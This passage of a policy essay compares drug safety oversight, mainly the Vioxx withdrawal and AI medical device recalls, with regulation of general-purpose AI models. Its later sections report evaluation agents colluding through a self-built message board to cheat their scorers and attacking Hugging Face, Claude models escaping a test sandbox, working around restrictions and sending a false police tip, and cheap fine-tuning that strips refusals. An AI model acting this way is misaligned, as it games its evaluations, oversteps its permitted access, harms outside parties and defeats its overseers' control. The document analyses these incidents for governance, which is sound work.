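| Health records from four European countries | Third quarter of 2000 | Researchers analysed them later |
| UK health records | 2001 or 2002, depending on the method | Researchers analysed them later |
| Merck's colon polyp trial | September 2004 | Yes, and it led to the withdrawal |
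| Spontaneous reports to the World Health Organization (WHO) | Fourth quarter of 2004 | Yes, but after the withdrawal |

Spontaneous reports came last. Patadia and colleagues found that the WHO's database contained no report of a heart attack linked to Vioxx until late 2003. It eventually held 2,422 such reports, and 93 per cent of the heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal. Older people with arthritis often have heart attacks anyway, so their doctors had little reason to suspect Vioxx until it was in the news. Lawyers looking for clients may also have encouraged late reports.

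Health records can reveal harm even when no doctor suspects the medicine. Using data from 2000, Patadia and colleagues found that European patients had about 4.5 times as many heart attacks while taking Vioxx as at other times. They did not correct for other differences that might explain this, and they estimate that getting access to the records would have taken another six months to a year.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) tested two methods of detecting the danger of Vioxx in British records, in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. The first method compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and detected the danger after the drug had been on the market for three years. The second compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with the same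 patient's use several months earlier, which cancels out lasting differences between patients, such as smoking. It detected the danger after two years. Over the whole period, however, the first method estimated the extra risk at 18 per cent and the second at 83 per cent. The second method exaggerates the risk when prescriptions are rising, as they were in Vioxx's early years.

These researchers also knew which drug and which illness to examine. A regulator that checked 1,000 drugs against 100 illnesses would make 100,000 comparisons, and a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms if no drug did any harm. Officials using health records would probably have suspected Vioxx earlier, but they would still have had to pick it out from many other suspect drugs.

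A similar study already under way in California could have settled part of the argument over VIGOR. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) found in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* that naproxen did not protect the heart, and that high doses of Vioxx carried about 3.6 times the cardiac risk of a competing drug. Their data ended in December 2001, but the full paper came out in February 2005, after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx.

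David Graham, the FDA scientist behind that study, told the Senate in November 2004 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and strokes in the United States, PBS reported. He thought 30 to 40 per cent of the victims had probably died, and called the episode "a profound regulatory failure", according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). His estimate is rough because it applied risks measured in trials to millions of other people. Moslemzadeh and colleagues' figure of a possible 1.3 million cases worldwide seems much too high, because it multiplies the polyp trial's excess of 16 cases per 1,000 patients by all 80 million users, many of whom took Vioxx only briefly.

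In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006), a Merck representative called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false". The company fought each lawsuit separately and won 11 of 16 trials, according to Chemistry World. On 9 November 2007, Merck announced a $4.85 billion settlement. Divided among all the victims in Graham's estimate, that would be roughly $35,000 to $55,000 each.

All three legal tools worked to some extent, but late. The FDA licensed Vioxx 13 months before it received the first trial that clearly showed the danger. Monitoring led to a label warning 22 months after that trial and a withdrawal more than four years after it. The settlement came three years after sales ended. The prospect of lawsuits may have led Merck to withdraw the drug sooner in 2004, but it did not stop Merck from selling Vioxx during the four years when the evidence was in dispute.

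In 2000, a regulator could have taken a middle course between banning Vioxx and letting its sales grow. Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*, suggests a two-year ban on advertising new drugs to the public, so that more evidence arrives before mass marketing. Under such a ban, fewer people would have taken Vioxx while scientists argued about naproxen, and patients who needed Vioxx could still have had it.

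### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical AI already goes through both approval and monitoring. Most medical AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is similar to one already on sale. The manufacturer usually doesn't have to test the device on new patients first.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Of these recalls, 43.4 per cent came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Most involved wrong diagnoses or measurements. Devices without reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Some devices were recalled more than once, so a few products could account for many of the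 early recalls.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The researchers searched both the FDA's database of device problems and safety notices from 18 European countries, and 22 of the 43 devices appeared in neither. The manufacturers may have found the faults in these devices themselves, or the search may have missed reports filed under another name.

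Ren and colleagues also found that reports of problems with how people used a device were a strong warning sign of a recall. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports, compared with 31 of the other 872. Testing the software alone could miss many of these problems, because they also depend on the hospital and its staff.

The median of 458 days for AI devices isn't comparable to the 4.2 years for medicines. A device recall may require only a software repair, whereas the FDA adds a boxed warning after deciding that a drug poses a serious danger. Many of the AI devices are also new, so faults that develop slowly haven't had time to appear.

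The reports about these devices are of poor quality. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports filed from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and about a third had no date. The data included two deaths, but according to the reports, the device caused neither. Two types of product, a system for identifying bacteria and a blood sugar monitor, accounted for 63 per cent of the reports. The paper states that fewer than five devices produced more than 98 per cent of the reports, but in its count by product type, the top four types account for only 82 per cent.

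Some AI faults can't be detected from a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of having a disease when only 30 of them have it. A doctor who sees one healthy patient will assume that this was one of the expected misses. To find the error, someone has to compare the predictions for many patients with what happened to them.

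### A product with no approved use

Unlike a medicine, a general-purpose AI model has no approved use, known dose or prescriber, and no health records show how many people used it. Nearly every use of such a model resembles off-label prescribing, in which a doctor prescribes a drug for a use that the regulator has not approved. But the doctor still knows the drug and the patient, whereas people often use a model with no professional involved.

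A monitoring authority would therefore struggle to calculate even a simple rate of harm. It would have to decide whether to measure the dose of a companion app by messages, hours of use or the intensity of the conversations. Counting users would leave out people who never used the model, such as those who receive a phishing email it wrote.

The comparison with medicines also suggests which AI harms people will notice soonest. An agent deleting a company's files is like a rare skin reaction, unusual enough that the victim will ask what caused it. Loneliness among companion-app users is more like the heart attacks in the Vioxx case, because it is common anyway and people seldom suspect a product. Reporting duties for developers will therefore work much better for deleted files than for loneliness.

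Developers have one large advantage over drug companies, because a hosted model's logs record its use directly and grow quickly. The European records on Vioxx covered about 5,600 person-years of use in 2000. An app with ten million regular users accumulates as much in about five hours, if each person counts as a user for all five hours.

But those logs don't show what happened to users afterwards. The Vioxx studies worked because researchers could link each patient's prescriptions to later heart attacks. Linking chatbot logs to hospital records would require users' consent or a new legal power.

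Developers can also run experiments that drug companies can't easily run after launch. If a developer suspects that an update makes its model flatter users, it can give the update to a random half of them and compare the conversations within days. Random assignment would avoid the kind of argument scientists had over naproxen. However, the experiment would reveal only effects that appear in the logs, and it would be hard to justify giving people a version the developer believes is harmful.

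Frequent changes also make slow harm harder to trace. Vioxx contained the same molecule for five years, whereas a hosted model may change several times a year. Even among AI devices for radiology, 44.9 per cent have had software updates, according to *From model failure to system harm*. Two years of data on a companion app may therefore cover a mixture of versions that are no longer in use.

A developer can repair or switch off a hosted model within hours, but the Vioxx case suggests that this speed may save little time. The argument over whether the drug was dangerous lasted four years, and withdrawing it took Merck far less time. Faster withdrawal helps most when the evidence is clear, as when an agent has visibly broken into another company's computers.

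An authority would have to require a study to get evidence on slow harm sooner. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry's power, argues that the FDA improved public knowledge of medicines by making companies invest in research and documentation. An AI authority could likewise require the maker of a popular companion app to fund an independent study of volunteers who share their usage and health records. Suppose 2 per cent of people normally develop depression in a year, and the app raises this to 3 per cent. A randomised study would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could easily recruit that many people from an app with millions of users, but the study would still take a year.

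## Can control at release reach internal use and downloadable models?

Most proposals for licensing, liability and monitoring treat release as the dividing line, so they may miss harm that happens before a model is released or after it is withdrawn. An AI model can harm people who have never used it while its developer is still testing it, whereas an unapproved drug can hurt only the people who take it, most of whom are trial patients. People can also keep using an open-weight model long after its developer has taken it down.

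### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems by giving hacking exercises to copies of them running as agents, each in a separate sandbox. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain what went wrong in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July.

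One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board that the others could reach. About 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026). The motive that appeared most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could fool the scorer. Many agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by obvious cheating. The attack on an outside company therefore grew partly out of a misunderstanding about scoring, which few people would have listed as a hazard.

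Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had not released. Roughly 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, part of the series that the US government cleared for a broad launch that same week.

OpenAI's engineers had a warning in May, when they noticed some unauthorised traffic, but they did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount this from a brief by a scientific panel that the UN set up. OpenAI wiped the message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. OpenAI told California that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

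The investigators' report explains why the agents attacked. It can't settle whether OpenAI had been careless, because the investigators' agreement with the company didn't cover how well its safeguards worked or how far the agents got into other systems.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that four Claude models had reached the open internet during tests built by an outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected them. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter Anthropic has since added that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends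 the task and alerts a person.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to The Business Times and Fortune.

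Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so internal use can pose a risk even when the public already has access to the model. A developer may give a released model more freedom in a test than a customer would.

### What a licence, a lawsuit or a reporting duty could have done

A release licence would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not released it. Licensing could even add to this kind of risk, because an authority would want developers to test models without safeguards, and OpenAI's agents escaped from such a test. A licence for the developer or the training run could set rules for the test environment, but to prevent a similar escape, an examiner would have to find the environment's weak point before the agents did, and this test involved 1,200 of them.

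Liability suits the attack better than it suits most AI harms, because Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly, could trace it, and had a wealthy defendant to sue. But the prospect of a lawsuit did not prevent it. The Philadelphia tip is a poor fit for liability because a message in a spam folder causes almost no loss to sue over, even though the same behaviour could send detectives after an innocent person.

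Monitoring had the best chance, because the first signs appeared about two months before the attack. But OpenAI was already monitoring its systems and misread the signs. A 72-hour reporting deadline also doesn't help the police while a tip goes unnoticed at the company for weeks.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent researchers, who would ideally run the investigation. If OpenAI had been required to explain the strange traffic in May to an outsider, someone might have asked what the agents were saying to each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a release is only the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and that a company should also record who classed an earlier incident as minor.

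### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. It also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, the legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with a community's safety or property, such as a factory that pollutes a river.

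Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew that its models were skilled at hacking and sometimes acted deceptively or destructively to complete a task. By his account, it removed their safeguards for testing, used a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

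OpenAI's liability depends largely on how precisely it had to foresee the harm. Probably nobody could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to find out how their exercises were scored. But if it is enough that OpenAI could expect its agents to escape and attack someone, the surprising details don't excuse it. European courts will face a similar choice when they decide how precisely to describe a defect that nobody could have discovered.

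Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Barmann (2026) also mentions monetary damages in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and court orders instead. The suit therefore tests whether a court can restrain a developer after a first accident, and only indirectly whether victims can get compensation.

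The penalties are hard to predict. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 violations would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, which is trivial for a company its size. If the court instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers, the limit would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published. The first argument may help OpenAI if the court compares its precautions with those of its competitors. But it could also hurt OpenAI, because if every major lab knew about the problem, it was foreseeable.

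Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter the following weekend, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling had been publicly reported by 5 December, so the theory remains untested.

Four days before California sued, four campaign groups asked the same court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) quotes the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Bonta likewise cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. If such statements help prove that harm was foreseeable, lawyers will advise developers to publish fewer of them. A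 legal duty to publish risk assessments would make that advice harder to follow.

### What happens to a model after people download it

A company that downloads an open-weight model gets a file that it can run on its own computers without an internet connection, copy, retrain and pass on under another name. The developer has no list of the copies and cannot send them commands. An authority can order websites to remove the file and forbid businesses to use it. A hospital would probably obey, but a criminal who already has a copy has no reason to, so withdrawal would mostly affect the users the authority is least worried about.

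Corrections are also voluntary. If the developer publishes a safer version, anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

Retraining can also remove the safeguards inside the model. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes its responses but leaves much of its knowledge in place. A little more training can undo those refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Even training on harmless data weakened the refusals somewhat, so a company that only wanted a friendlier shop assistant could damage them by accident. The researchers used OpenAI's own retraining service, where OpenAI could respond by screening the data or testing the result, but nobody can impose those checks on a downloaded copy.

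Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats before training small models. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material. However, they could still use dangerous information in a prompt, and developers can filter out only the dangers they have thought of.

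### The months between closed and open models

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in late 2025. At the rate METR measured for time horizons, a model seven months behind would complete tasks only about a quarter as long. The lag behind models that laboratories keep for internal use is larger, though outsiders can't measure it.

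The lag gives authorities a warning period. If a hosted model proves good at breaking into hospital networks, hospitals have some months to fix their systems before anyone can download a model that does the same. Monitoring hosted models therefore helps protect against open-weight ones too, provided that those at risk use the time to prepare.

Downloadable Chinese models limit what an American licence could achieve. If the US government refused to let American developers publish their models, people could still download the Chinese ones. China's filing rules don't prevent this, because they don't cover files that people outside China download.

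### Why publish a model at all?

Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal workings without the developer's permission. They can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a hosted model may change within a week. METR's investigators, by contrast, depended on OpenAI for access and had to accept its limits on their questions.

Open models also make customers less dependent on a few companies. A clinic can run one on its own machines, keep patients' conversations on site, and keep working if a government order shuts down a hosted service, as happened to Fable 5 in June. Small firms can build on a good model without paying a competitor for access.

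Supporters add that an authority should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with a model beyond what they could already do with search engines or existing models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and found too little research to measure the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded the same year that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but that the government should monitor the risks and be ready to act.

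Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, but it can mislead over a series of them. Suppose each new open model raises an amateur's chance of completing an attack by two percentage points over the previous one. A regulator could approve ten in a row as minor changes, and together they would raise the chance by twenty points. A regulator that is ready to act can also do less about an open model than a hosted one, because it can stop only the next release.

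### Moving the line away from release

Several proposals would have the law act before release, or whether or not a release ever happens.

| Remedy | What it might have done in July | What it does about downloaded copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice before training | Told an authority that the internal model was coming | Lets an authority raise the issue before publication |
| Duties covering internal use | Required OpenAI to secure its tests and report escapes | Nothing, unless the developer later publishes the model |
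| Disclosure of AI's part in building new models | Little directly | Nothing |
| Power to order a shutdown | Stopped the agents, once officials knew about them | Nothing on machines outside the company's control |

Notifying an authority before training takes developers little effort, but it gives the authority little information about how the model will behave. Its main advantage is that the authority can ask the developer to filter dangerous texts out of the data before training starts. If the authority first hears of an open-weight model at its release, it is too late to ask for this.

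Duties covering internal use are the most relevant to the July attack. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly reports on internal use would be too slow for an attack that lasted two and a half days, but they might have led OpenAI to examine the signs in May more closely. The drawback is that officials would be supervising research, where a company may start and abandon many experiments in a week. A duty limited to agents with hacking skills or access to outside systems would be less burdensome, though it might not have covered a small model filling in a police form.

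In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). An internal model can affect the public even if it is never released. If it writes the code or chooses the training data for its successor, a fault could pass into a model that millions of people use. Disclosure would show officials where to look for such faults, but it would not prevent them.

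On 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a way to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or other limits in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

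Loss of control is itself a ground for an order, so officials might not have to predict mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage, which the FRONTIER Act would require. But they can't order a shutdown before they know that something is wrong, and in July even OpenAI didn't know until its victim called. An order could still have helped after that, because according to Greenblatt, agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The order would have had to cover the whole evaluation, since agents that lost one message board soon built another.
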